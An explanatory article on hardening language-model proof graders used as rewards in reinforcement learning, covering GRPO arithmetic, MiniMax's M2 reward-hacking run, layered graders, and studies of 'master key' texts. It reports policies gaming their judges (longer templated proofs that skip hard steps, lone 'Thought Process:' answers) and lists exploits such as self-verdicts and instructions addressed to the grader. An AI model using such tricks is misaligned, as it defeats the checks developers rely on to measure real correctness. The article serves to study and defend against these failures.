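# Hardening language-model proof graders against exploitation during reinforcement learning

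## What is a proof grader, and why does training put pressure on it?

A proof grader reads a mathematical proof written in ordinary language and returns a score. Developers use graders to compare language models and to train them by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the scores determine which kinds of attempt become more likely. The model being trained is called the policy. The grader usually consists of language models too. Each call that returns a verdict is called a judge, and a grader may have one judge or sixteen. Because training acts only on the score, the grader's mistakes can shape what the policy learns.

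### Why a language model does the grading

A program can easily score a problem with a short final answer by comparing the model's answer with the known one and returning 1 or 0. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) uses as examples two competition problems that show why this fails for proofs. One, from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, asks for a proof that for every large enough odd n, the digits of n^k written in base 2n all exceed a given number d, so there is no final answer to compare. The other, from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), asks for all positive integers a and b such that the greatest common divisor of a^n + b and b^n + a is the same for all large n. Its answer, a = b = 1, is easy to guess from small cases, and the hard part is proving that no other pair works.

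Training on final answers also seems to leave models bad at judging proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025), which describes DeepSeek's proof-writing model, reports that models trained this way often declare wrong proofs valid even when the flaws are obvious.

A proof assistant such as Lean looks like a natural remedy. Proofs in Lean are written as computer code, and a program checks every step. If the policy writes its proofs in Lean, the result of that check can serve as the reward. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses this approach to reward both the whole proof and each tactic, a single command within the proof. Models are able to use Lean. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports a system that solved 243 of the 244 test problems in miniF2F, a standard set of formalized competition problems.

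Most people read and write proofs in ordinary language, and these must be translated before Lean can check them. Ma and colleagues called automatic translation brittle in 2025. Models have improved a good deal since then, but Lean still certifies only the translation, and a capable translator might repair a gap in the original without reporting it. Cost is also a problem. In *h1* (2026), which ran general-purpose models in a simple loop, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 problems from the formal benchmark FATE-X at $38 per problem. That price includes finding the proof as well as formalizing it, so checking a finished proof should be cheaper, but one training step can require two thousand verdicts. Human experts are accurate but far too slow for that volume, so training uses a language model as the judge.

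### One training step

In each training step, the policy writes several proofs for each problem in a batch, the grader scores them, and an update rule uses the scores to make small changes to the policy's parameters. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, NVIDIA's account of an olympiad system, used 128 problems with 16 attempts each, or 2,048 proofs per step. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, trained a much smaller model on 64 problems per step, also with 16 attempts each. They chose a 20-billion-parameter judge because it graded nearly as well as a 120-billion-parameter one and was faster.

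A common update rule is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For one problem, let the G attempts have scores r₁ to r_G. The advantage of attempt i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores spread. A positive advantage makes every token (word or word fragment) of that attempt more probable in future, a negative one makes it less probable, and the size sets how strongly. An earlier method, PPO, trained a separate network to estimate what score to expect. GRPO uses the group's own mean, which saves memory and computation.

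Suppose the grader marks a group of four proofs out of 7 and gives them 7, 2, 2 and 1. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is √5.5, about 2.35. Now suppose the first proof is fluent nonsense that an expert would have given a 1.

| Attempt | Grader's score | Advantage in training | Expert's score | Advantage under the expert's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | +1.71 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.43 | 2 | +1 |
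| 3 | 2 | −0.43 | 2 | +1 |
| 4 | 1 | −0.85 | 1 | −1 |

One grading mistake has reversed the direction of learning for three of the four attempts. Training now makes the nonsense more likely and the two proofs with some real progress less likely, because the inflated score raised the mean above their scores.

When the grader only accepts or rejects, the arithmetic is simpler still. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that if the grader accepts k attempts out of G, the update for that problem points from the average rejected attempt towards the average accepted one, with a multiplier of √(k(G−k))/G. A unanimous group therefore teaches nothing. With eight attempts and four acceptances, the advantages are +1 and −1. With a single acceptance, the accepted attempt gets +2.65 and each of the others −0.38. (Some software computes the spread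 with G−1 in place of G, which brings 2.65 down to 2.47.)

When all eight proofs for a hard problem are wrong, the group has no effect if the grader rejects them all, but if the grader wrongly accepts one, the group's only effect is to promote that mistake. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) saw something similar in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, where they trained a small policy on short-answer mathematics against various judges. Exploitation appeared only on problems that the untrained policy had solved once or twice in eight tries, where an accepted exploit received about 2.6 times the advantage it received on easy problems.

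*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticizes dividing by the spread because it gives different problems different weights. The Dr. GRPO variant omits this division. A single accepted attempt out of eight then gets an advantage of 0.875, compared with 0.5 for each accepted attempt when half are accepted, so rare acceptances get less extra weight. The advantage keeps the same sign, however, so training still reinforces a wrongly accepted proof.

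### False acceptance, false rejection and reward hacking

A false acceptance is a wrong proof that the grader marks as correct, and the false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong proofs it accepts. A false rejection is a correct proof that the grader marks as wrong, and the false-rejection rate is the share of correct proofs it rejects. The two rates can differ widely within one grader. Moshkov and colleagues tested versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron model as judges on 300 mostly difficult proofs, using the verdicts of a jury of three other companies' models as a proxy for the truth. The general-release version accepted 31.6% of the wrong proofs and rejected 22.8% of the correct ones. A version fine-tuned on proof writing and proof checking accepted 4.5% of the wrong proofs but rejected 69.1% of the correct ones.

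Some papers report precision and recall instead. Recall is the share of correct proofs that the grader accepts, so it equals one minus the false-rejection rate. Precision is the share of accepted proofs that are correct. It depends on what share of the test proofs were correct, so readers need that figure to convert precision into a false-acceptance rate.

False rejections and false acceptances harm training in different ways. A false rejection denies reward to a correct proof. If these errors are random, they mostly slow training, but a grader that keeps rejecting one valid style of argument will teach the policy to avoid that style. A false acceptance rewards an incorrect proof, which pushes the policy towards producing similar ones. If this goes on long enough, the result is reward hacking, in which the grader's scores rise without a matching rise in correct proofs. This can happen without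 any intent to deceive, because the update rule treats all high scores alike, whether or not the proofs are correct.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when the grader's score rises while correctness falls. Let p be the share of attempts that the grader accepts and q the share of those acceptances that are wrong. The share of attempts that are both accepted and correct is then p(1−q). If p rises from 40% to 60% during training while q rises from 10% to 50%, the reward increases by half, but this share falls from 36% to 30%. In general, it falls whenever the loss from a growing q outweighs the gain from a growing p.

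Their analysis, which assumes a fixed grader that never rejects a right answer, identifies two forces that can increase q. The first is self-reinforcing, because the larger the share of accepted attempts that are wrong, the more those attempts contribute to the next update. The second arises when a change that makes right proofs more likely than rejected ones also favours wrongly accepted proofs over right ones. The model then learns to prove things and to fool the grader at the same time, at least for a while. A shift towards a tidy, confident layout might be such a change. The second force can also work in the opposite direction and keep q down, so reward hacking is not inevitable even with an imperfect grader.

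### Why accuracy on a fixed test is not enough

A developer would normally choose a grader by measuring its average accuracy on a collection of proofs that experts have already marked. But training does not keep the policy's proofs similar to those in the collection. For example, a grader might accept 10 of 1,000 wrong proofs in a test, a false-acceptance rate of 1%, and all ten might skip the hardest step by calling it well known. If the policy learns to do the same, the grader's false-acceptance rate on the policy's wrong proofs can rise close to 100%, even though its rate on the original test would still be 1%.

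A grader's mistakes matter for training if they follow a pattern that the policy can reproduce, and the grader's accuracy does not show whether they do. In short-answer experiments by Lyu and colleagues, policies exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy more often than a related judge with 93.3% accuracy. MiniMax's *MaxProof* describes a run in which the share of proof attempts that scored high in training but low with an independent grader rose from 2.9% to 8.0%.

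*DeepSeekMath* warned in 2024 that an old reward model may not be good enough for the current policy, and tried retraining it on the policy's newer outputs. Shao and colleagues made this retraining a regular part of their method. As their proof writer improved, it produced proofs whose flaws the verifier could miss in a single pass, and they trained the next verifier on these proofs. Retraining narrows the gap between the verifier and the policy, but the policy then trains against the new verifier.

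### What a designer can change

Ma and colleagues compared graders by varying the underlying model, the material it receives, its instructions, the sequence of steps and the number of repeated runs. For a grader that supplies rewards, the main choices are these:

- What the judge sees. It needs the problem and the proof. It may also get a reference solution, which is a known correct proof, or a marking scheme, which lists points for partial results, zero-credit items and deductions, usually out of 7. The judge in QED-Nano had a marking scheme, while the verifier in NVIDIA's competition system had neither.
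- What the judge must output, and under what instructions. The DeepSeek verifier first lists the problems it finds, then gives 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors and 0 for a fatal flaw. Wording alone can move the result a long way. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), one prompt gave a Qwen model 33% precision and 87% recall, and another gave the same model 76% and 56%.
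- How many judges there are, whether they come from different models, and how the grader combines their verdicts.
- Which tools a judge can call, such as Lean or a program that does algebra. NVIDIA's competition system used none.
- Where the pass mark lies. In the NVIDIA test, a panel that required all 16 judgments to be favourable accepted 1.1% of wrong proofs and rejected 81.3% of right ones. When 12 favourable judgments were enough, the figures were 25.4% and 30.9%.

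### What counts as evidence that a grader held up

A rising reward curve does not show that the policy is writing more correct proofs. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing a case in which every response the grader accepts is correct with one in which some are wrong. The grader returns the same scores in both cases, so the training records have the same distribution, and any alarm that relies only on those records will go off equally often in both. Detecting the wrong proofs therefore requires outside information about correctness. That information has to cover the proofs the policy is writing now, because earlier proofs may not contain a newly learned exploit.

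An exact check is the cleanest source of ground truth. Lyu and colleagues kept a rule-based answer checker hidden from the policy and ran it every ten steps. It agreed with a blind hand audit on 195 of 200 responses. The check worked because the problems had whole-number answers, and proofs in prose rarely allow a comparable one.

Human experts are the next best option, but they usually read only a sample. In the QED-Nano project, an experienced evaluator read some of the finished model's proofs and found no clear evidence of reward hacking. The evaluator agreed with the automated grader on most problems and differed substantially on one, a computation-heavy solution with an algebraic error. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the automated grader in that comparison was Gemini 3 Pro, which the team used for evaluation, and not the smaller judge that had supplied the reward.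 Checking only the finished model's proofs also reveals little about what happened during training.

A stronger independent grader can score the policy throughout training. Moshkov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 do this on 133 separate problems, and its scores rose along with the reward. However, two language models may make the same mistake. At the 2026 IMO, NVIDIA's internal verifier and an independent jury of models both gave the system's submissions about 32 points out of 42, while the official graders gave 30. The whole difference came from two problems on which each submission earned one point, and Moshkov and colleagues attribute it to a blind spot that the model graders share.

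## What happened when proof graders were used as the reward in large training runs?

The fullest public account of a proof grader failing during training comes from MiniMax, a Chinese company that develops general-purpose language models. While developing its M2 series, MiniMax trained a policy against a single-judge grader, and the policy learned to exploit the judge. The company then built a much more elaborate grader for its next model, M3. It described both efforts and M3's olympiad results in June 2026. A month earlier, Shanghai AI Laboratory and several universities had presented SU-01, a smaller model trained with a simpler grader, and reported no exploitation.

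### How the policy exploited a single judge

In the M2 run, one judge compared each proof with a marking scheme, and its score became the reward. The training metrics looked healthy for several hundred steps. A closer look at the proofs turned up four habits that had spread through the policy's output:

- Proofs got longer. The average visible proof grew from about 3,500 characters to 10,000, and the hidden reasoning before it grew faster still. A long proof is more likely to contain the phrases a marking scheme asks for, and its gaps are harder to spot.
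- Proofs took on a fixed format. Between 70% and 80% came to have numbered step headings, a "Verification" section and similar furniture. The share opening with "We are given" rose from about 10% to 90%.
- Proofs skipped the hard part. Where the difficult argument belonged, the policy wrote "it can be shown" or "after simplification".
- Proofs drifted towards the tastes of this particular judge, using phrasings it rewarded and making errors it tended to forgive.

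Long, uniform proofs are not wrong in themselves, and MiniMax published no experiment, such as removing the headings and regrading, to show how much each feature raised the score. The evidence for reward hacking comes from comparing the training scores with those of an independent scorer. The share of attempts that got at least 0.7 out of 1 in training but at most 0.3 from the independent scorer rose from 2.9% to 8.0%.

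The 8% figure is a share of all attempts, including the many that scored badly and so were not reinforced. The problem was far worse among the attempts that training rewarded most. MiniMax took 30 proofs with perfect training scores from steps 200 to 250 and gave them to an independent judge, which rated 17% of them correct, 50% partially correct and 33% incorrect. Their average score was 0.99 in training and 0.55 with the independent judge. The training metrics still looked healthy during those steps.

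MiniMax later gathered the warning signs into a dashboard. According to its shorter web report, the dashboard tracks nine signals, including the gap between training and evaluation scores, changes in length, the spread of templates and stock openings, hand-waving phrases, and how often the hidden reasoning contains "Wait"-style self-corrections. Most of these take little compute. They can show that the policy's style is changing quickly, but someone still has to check whether the mathematics is getting worse.

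### The independent judge made mistakes too

MiniMax calls the independent scorer in its audit an "expert judge", but it was presumably a language model, because MiniMax describes prompting it with the problem, the reference solution and the marking scheme. The company published one example of each of the four habits. All four proofs had perfect training scores, but the independent judge gave them 0.1 or less. For two of them, the published reasons for rejecting the proof are mathematically wrong.

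One of these is a 2010 IMO problem about whether two kinds of move, starting from six boxes with one coin each, can empty the first five boxes and leave exactly 2010^(2010^2010) coins in the sixth. The correct answer is yes. The policy's answer was also yes, but it had no proof. Its argument was that it could adjust a certain weighted count of the coins by any amount, which it never proved, and that it had found no obstruction. The judge rejected the answer with an invented disproof, based on the false claim that another weighted sum never changes modulo 2011. That sum starts at 63, and the legal move of taking a coin from the first box and putting two in the second changes it to 66.

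The other is a Russian problem that calls a positive integer n unlucky if no integers x and y greater than 1 give n = (x² − 1)/(y² − 1). The policy claimed that every odd square from 9 upwards is unlucky, and wrote only that substitution "leads to contradictions". The judge offered 9 = (5² − 1)/(2² − 1) as a counterexample, but that fraction equals 8. The number 9 is unlucky, since the equation reduces to (3y − x)(3y + x) = 8, whose only solution in positive integers has y = 1. The policy's claim is still false, because 225 is an odd square and equals (26² − 1)/(2² − 1).

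Both proofs deserved to be rejected, so these mistakes do not overturn the finding that the training judge was far too lenient. But they mean that the 17% and the 8.0% are estimates from a fallible judge whose error rate is unknown. Random judging error is less likely to explain the rise to 8.0%, because it would have been present from the start.

A third example shows how bad data can contribute to exploitation. The problem was about covering a floor with tiles "shown in the figure", but the figure was missing from the training text. The policy assumed a 2×2 square, dismissed the other shapes in a sentence, and worked through the cases under tidy headings. It could not have written a sound proof without knowing the shape, but the training judge still gave it full marks.

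### The four layers of the new grader

MiniMax concluded that a grader used as a reward should accept as few incorrect proofs as possible, even if it rejects more correct ones. DeepSeek had trained a model to verify its own proofs, but MiniMax's M-series models were not yet good enough at verification to do the same. MiniMax instead used external frontier models and kept the grader fixed throughout M3's proof training.

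Ordinary code checks each proof before it can reach a judge, and gives zero to empty proofs, unclosed reasoning blocks, looping boilerplate and anything over a length limit. MiniMax presents this filter as a defence against the length and format exploits. Its effect on length depends on the limit, which the company does not disclose, because a proof could triple in length and still fit under a generous one.

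A separate model then rewrites what is left in a uniform layout, without the stock openings, step headings and verification sections. This is meant to stop the policy from earning reward through format or through phrasing that raises a judge's score. But because the judges now grade the rewritten text, the policy gets credit for a step it never wrote if the rewriting model fills a gap. MiniMax describes the same risk in its verifier for test-time search, which could "ghostwrite" an incomplete proof into a perfect one. Instructing that verifier to separate what the proof contains from what it had inferred itself brought some of the largest gains, though the company gives no figures. MiniMax reports no check on whether the rewriting step preserves errors.

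Three judges score the cleaned-up proof in parallel, using two different models. Two use the marking scheme, and the third looks for errors without it. This layer is meant to catch skipped steps. A proof that mentions everything on the marking scheme may satisfy a judge using it even if it skips steps, while a judge without the scheme has to check whether each step follows.

The reward is the lowest of the three judges' scores, so a proof gets a high reward only if all three judges score it highly. This protects training only to the extent that the judges do not miss the same errors.

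MiniMax also drops any group of attempts whose scores are too close together. Dividing by the spread of scores, as GRPO does, turns small differences into strong signals. If four attempts score 2, 2, 2 and 3 out of 7, the last one gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as if they had scored 0, 0, 0 and 7. One point of judging noise can therefore produce as strong a signal as a complete proof. Dropping these groups removes the noise but doesn't protect against a confident false acceptance, because a wrong proof that scores 7 among zeros creates a large spread.

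Grading one proof this way takes from a few seconds to tens of seconds, and MiniMax says the pipeline noticeably slowed training. It is unknown whether every layer is worth the added time, because the company reports no experiment that removes one layer at a time. It also gives no false-acceptance rate for the new grader during M3's training and has not published a repeat of the audit of 30 perfect-score proofs, which would have been the most direct comparison with the old grader.

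### What training gained and what search added

M3's headline results come from a search procedure that runs after training. For each problem, the model writes 32 proofs and checks each of them four times, keeping the lowest score. It then picks up to four promising proofs per round and writes two revisions of each, one that repairs its errors and one that tries a different approach. After at most ten rounds, a knockout tournament between the leading proofs determines the submission. A hard problem can therefore use up to 112 proofs and 448 checks.

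| Contest (out of 42) | M3, single attempt | M3 with search | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 27 | 35 | +8 |
| USAMO 2026 | 26 | 36 | +10 |

MiniMax attributes the differences to the search and argues that sampling 32 proofs alone would have gained far less than ten points. But in its round-by-round scores for the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), the best of the 32 initial proofs for each problem already total 36 points, the same as the final score, so sampling and selection may account for the whole gain. (These scores conflict with a note on Problem 6, according to which the first full-mark proof came in the fourth round.) Refinement did raise the best proof of Problem 2 from 2 points to 6, but the tournament then selected a 2-point proof for submission. MiniMax says the model comparing the proofs preferred that proof's style.

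On the IMO, refinement seems to have mattered much more. The best initial proofs total only 24 points, while the submitted ones total 35. But 24 is less than the 27 points listed for a single attempt, and the best of 32 attempts should not normally do worse than one. Most likely, a stricter grader scored the proofs inside the search. If so, the table's eight-point difference, from 27 to 35, reflects both the search and the change of grader.

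It is even harder to isolate how much training with the new grader contributed to the finished model's scores of 27 and 26. The released M3 merges three specialists, which learned to write proofs, find errors and repair proofs, and MiniMax gives no contest score for the model before its proof training.

The final proofs offer some indirect evidence. The company had unnamed experts review the submitted solutions, and they judged all nine full-mark proofs complete and correct. The proof published for Problem 1 of IMO 2025 has at least one slip. It states that any three collinear points in a small triangular grid lie on the line x + y = 4, although three of the points also lie on x = 1. The resulting conclusion is true, so the slip is easy to repair. The larger limitation is that these nine proofs came out of a long selection process, while the reward in training was applied to ordinary first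 attempts.

Strict grading may also have made M3's proofs less insightful. The review found that its proofs for three fairly routine IMO problems were correct but relied on exhaustive case analysis and missed the underlying structure. MiniMax suggests that a reward that penalizes any doubtful step teaches the policy to argue in the most defensible way. That tradeoff is reasonable if the goal is correct proofs, but less attractive if people are supposed to learn from them.

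Finally, the search does not independently test the training grader, because the search's verifier learned from that grader's verdicts and error reports. The company sees this shared standard as an advantage, and it does help consistency. But a type of error that the training grader overlooked is likely to get through the search too.

### SU-01: one verdict per proof

Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method to train SU-01, which they describe in *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*. They fine-tuned an existing 30-billion-parameter reasoning model on 338,000 worked examples, then ran 200 steps of reinforcement learning. In the first 96 steps, the reward depended on whether the final answer was right. In the remaining 104, it depended on the whole proof, except for physics problems.

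The proof reward came from DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that Shao, Luo and colleagues had trained to write and verify proofs. Given the problem and the full solution, it returned 1 if the argument was valid, rigorous and complete, and 0 otherwise. The policy made eight attempts at each problem. Shao and colleagues had kept retraining their verifier, but the SU-01 team used the finished model as a fixed outside grader, so it could not adapt to new patterns in the policy's proofs.

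Li and colleagues warned that this reward was "more vulnerable to judge artifacts" than answer checking. As a defence, they filtered out responses that contained leaked formatting tokens, unbalanced reasoning markers or severe repetition, replacing each with a harmless fallback answer before grading. This filter is roughly equivalent to the rule-based one in M3's grader. SU-01 had no counterpart to the other three layers of M3's grader, so a well-formatted proof that skipped the crucial step was judged only once.

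The way the training reused rare successes could have made false acceptances more harmful. When exactly one of the eight attempts at a problem succeeded, the system stored that attempt and mixed it into later training so that the policy could learn from it. On very hard problems, though, a lone success is often a grading mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that the policy proves a problem in 2% of its attempts, and the grader accepts every correct proof and 5% of the wrong ones. Then 71% of the accepted proofs are wrong. The real rates are unknown. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the reward is noisy, and argue that a lone success is more trustworthy when the grader judges the proof than when only the final answer is matched. That comparison seems right, but how many stored proofs are wrong still depends on the false-acceptance rate on hard problems, which they do not report.

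The benchmark scores suggest that the model learned something useful from the proof stage. In the table below, ProofBench is a set of olympiad-style proof problems with a basic and an advanced part, and AnswerBench checks only final answers.

| Stage | AnswerBench | ProofBench, basic | ProofBench, advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 69.2% | 33.8% | 6.2% |
| After fine-tuning | 59.8% | 57.6% | 14.8% |
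| After answer-based training | 77.2% | 76.7% | 25.2% |
| After proof-based training | 77.5% | 77.1% | 38.1% |
| With search at test time | not given | 91.0% | 49.5% |

The last training stage raised the advanced score by 12.9 points and left the other two almost unchanged, as one would hope from a reward for rigour. ProofBench was graded by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, not the model used as the grader in training, so the policy had not merely learned to satisfy its training grader. Still, both graders are language models and may favour the same features in a proof. The stage also introduced the stored successes and exercises in repairing failed proofs, and Li and colleagues do not separate their effects from that of the new reward.

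SU-01's contest results have a similar problem to M3's, because different graders marked the scores with and without search. An automatic grader marked the single attempts, which scored 21 on IMO 2025 and 15 on USAMO 2026. Three olympiad gold medallists marked the proofs from the search, which scored 35 on both contests. The gains of 14 and 20 points are therefore not purely the effect of search. The final totals are still better supported than most in this field, because human experts read the proofs and the lowest of their scores counted. They gave full marks on ten of the twelve problems and nothing on the other two.

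Li and colleagues do not report auditing the proofs SU-01 wrote during training or comparing its reward with an independent score over time.

### Why the absence of a reported exploit says little

The published checks differ a great deal from run to run. The table adds NVIDIA's Nemotron run, whose reward largely followed DeepSeek's design.

| Run | Grader used as reward | Published check on exploitation during training | Who marked the contest proofs |
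|---|---|---|---|
| M2 | One judge with a marking scheme | Independent scorer, style statistics, audit of 30 proofs | No contest result given |
| M3 | Two clean-up layers, three judges, lowest score | No error rate given | Unidentified experts reviewed the submitted proofs |
| SU-01 | Format filter, one verdict from DeepSeekMath-V2 | None | Gold medallists, for proofs from the search |
| Nemotron | Largely DeepSeek's reward design | GPT-5.5 scores on separate problems | Official IMO graders |

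Of the four runs, only M2's has a documented exploit, but MiniMax also looked hardest for one, so this doesn't show that M2's grader was the worst. If MiniMax had published only the reward curve, the run would have looked successful for several hundred steps. Companies also choose which runs to describe, and an embarrassing failure is easier to write about once a better model has replaced it.

The length of training is another reason for caution. SU-01 had 104 steps of proof-based reward, while the audited M2 proofs came from steps 200 to 250. The step counts are not directly comparable, because batch sizes and updates per step differ. But a short run gives a policy less time to find a weakness, so SU-01's grader might have failed if training had continued.

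The move from M2 to M3 also isn't a controlled test of the layered grader, because the underlying model changed along with the grader. Without the missing error rate, we can't tell whether exploitation fell. The design addresses the failures the company had seen and is probably much harder to fool than a single judge, but we can't determine how much harder from the published numbers.

The NVIDIA run is the easiest for outsiders to investigate because Moshkov and colleagues released the trained model, the problems used for reinforcement learning and the training code. Anyone with enough computing power can generate new proofs from the finished model and pay experts to mark them. Finding out what happened during training would mean repeating it, and the original setup used 272 machines with four GPUs each.

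## Which meaningless or misleading texts do graders accept?

The M2 policy still had to write something that looked like a proof. Some judges accept responses with no mathematics in them at all, and some give credit for a sentence claiming that the answer is correct. Most of the evidence comes from short-answer problems, where the judge compares a response with a known final answer. The texts fall into four kinds:

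- Empty symbols: a blank space, a punctuation mark or a string of gibberish in place of an answer.
- Openers: phrases such as "Thought process:" that announce a solution without giving one.
- Self-verdicts: statements that the solution is correct, complete or meets the marking criteria.
- Embedded instructions: sentences addressed to the grader, for example a request to overlook missing steps.

Researchers call a symbol or opening phrase a master key if a judge wrongly accepts it on many problems. Other exploits contain real mathematics, such as an easier problem and its solution appended to the response. These mainly test how well a grader checks each step.

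### Why a judge may continue the text instead of assessing it

A language model predicts each token from all the text before it. A model acting as a judge receives the grading instructions, the problem and the response as one sequence, with no hard barrier between the text it should follow and the text it should assess.

A response that consists only of "Thought process:" may lead a judge that reasons in writing to produce a solution itself, because a solution usually follows that phrase in ordinary writing. If the judge gets the right answer, it may match that answer to the reference and accept the response, even though the policy solved nothing. A self-verdict, in which the response declares its own answer correct, can have a similar effect, because a judge that starts its assessment by restating that claim is likely to keep agreeing with it.

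Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that judges that write out their reasoning are easier to mislead than judges that return only a verdict, because a misleading text can steer the written reasoning. This is plausible, but it can't be the full explanation, because many judges that return only yes or no also accept empty responses.

### Ten short texts that fool many judges

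Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found the problem when a training run collapsed. They were training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on 30,000 questions, with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as the judge. The judge received the question, the response and the reference answer. During training, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 separate questions, 94.3% of the trained policy's responses consisted only of "Thought Process:", and most of the others were similar openers. The judge marked about 90% of these responses correct.

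The team then tried ten master keys on about 18,000 questions, which ranged from school arithmetic to competition mathematics and general science. Four of the keys were blank or punctuation marks, and six were openers, including translations of "Solution" into Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The team prompted general-purpose judges to answer only yes or no, and to answer no if a solution was unclear or incomplete.

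The table gives the share of these empty responses that each judge accepted. The last two rows show the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model after fine-tuning on 160,000 labelled responses, without and then with 20,000 added negative examples.

| Judge | Average | Highest rate for one text on one question set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
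| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned with negative examples | 0.1% | 2.9% |

An ordinary accuracy test would have given little sign of this weakness. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge scored 94.3% on VerifyBench, a public test of answer checking, and its agreement with human annotators was almost as high as GPT-4o's. Real responses in such tests usually contain an answer, so the tests rarely show how a judge handles a response without one.

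The rates also depend heavily on the questions, so a developer can't assume that a rate measured on one kind of problem will hold on another. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 0.7% of the empty responses on a general multi-subject set but 28.2% on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). o1 accepted only 0.4% on the AIME problems but 17.6% on grade-school arithmetic.

Larger judges were not reliably safer. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters combined good accuracy with low acceptance of master keys, but acceptance rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a large model tends to solve the question itself and then compare the reference with its own answer instead of the policy's. The mathematics results support this explanation. Removing the question from the prompt cut the 72-billion-parameter judge's acceptance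 from 87.6% to zero on grade-school arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on harder school mathematics. On a broad set of open-ended reasoning questions, however, acceptance fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so this tendency cannot be the only cause.

The same experiments give mixed evidence on written reasoning. When the judges reasoned step by step and took a majority vote over five runs, the average acceptance rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for the 7-billion-parameter one. Reasoning and voting were introduced together, so their effects can't be separated. The low average for o1, which reasons before it answers, suggests that reasoning isn't harmful in itself.

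### How newer judges fare

*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) tried the same ten texts on open models released in late 2024 and 2025. It counted a problem as a failure if the model accepted any of the ten texts for it, so its rates are higher than the averages above.

| Judge | AIME problems | Grade-school arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 81.8% | 98.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.7% | 98.7% |
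| Gemma 3 4B | 41.6% | 92.2% |

A newer generation of models still had the weakness. But these models are well behind today's best, and a current frontier model may reject a lone colon almost every time. Published rates for current frontier models seem scarce. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on verifier errors, still gives the 2025 figures for GPT-4o and o1.

A policy is also more likely to add a misleading phrase to a real attempt than to submit the phrase alone. Li, Wu and Liu appended a wider set of texts to incorrect solutions and found much lower acceptance rates. The rates were at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges and 27.5% for a small Llama model, but 58.1% for Omni-Judge, a Llama-based model fine-tuned to check mathematical answers.

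### A more accurate verifier that training exploited

The rule-based answer checkers that Huang and colleagues studied almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected about 14% of right ones, for instance because they did not recognize 45° and π/4 as the same angle. The team therefore had a language model recheck every answer the rules rejected.

They used two versions of this second judge. One was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, without further training. The other was the same model fine-tuned on about 20,000 of its own judgments that agreed with GPT-4o's. On answers that the rules had rejected, fine-tuning raised precision from 68% to 73% and recall from 49% to 62%, so the fine-tuned version looked like the better choice.

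The team then trained a policy against each version of the judge and had GPT-4o score samples of its responses as a check. With the untuned judge, the reward and GPT-4o's score stayed close, and the policy averaged 57.3% across six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% with the rules alone. With the fine-tuned judge, the reward rose sharply after about 450 iterations, while GPT-4o's score eventually fell steeply. The policy was producing single symbols or long stretches of gibberish. The best checkpoint from before this collapse averaged only 55.6%. The fine-tuned judge failed in the same way after about 400 steps on a second mathematics dataset and about 200 steps on science questions.

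The team then tested both versions on 471 problems with different kinds of text. The last column shows results for xVerify-3B, a model that other researchers trained to return only a verdict.

| Text in place of an answer | Untuned judge | Fine-tuned judge | xVerify-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty symbols | 23.6% | 29.5% | 0.2% |
| Gibberish | 20.8% | 10.6% | 0.0% |
| Misleading openings, including self-verdicts | 21.7% | 35.0% | 0.2% |
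| Embedded instructions | 5.3% | 16.1% | 0.4% |

Fine-tuning made the judge more likely to accept three of these kinds of text. It made the judge accept gibberish half as often, yet gibberish was one of the two exploits that the policy learned. The untuned judge accepted nearly a quarter of the empty symbols, but no policy exploited that judge. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find the exploit. Acceptance rates alone don't predict which exploit will appear, because that also depends on how often the policy produces each kind of text.

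Fine-tuning may not have been the only cause of the collapse. The fine-tuned judge's prompt included the question, whereas the untuned judge's prompt in the accuracy tests omitted it and included an instruction to reject nonsense. Given what the master-key experiments showed about removing the question, this difference could have contributed.

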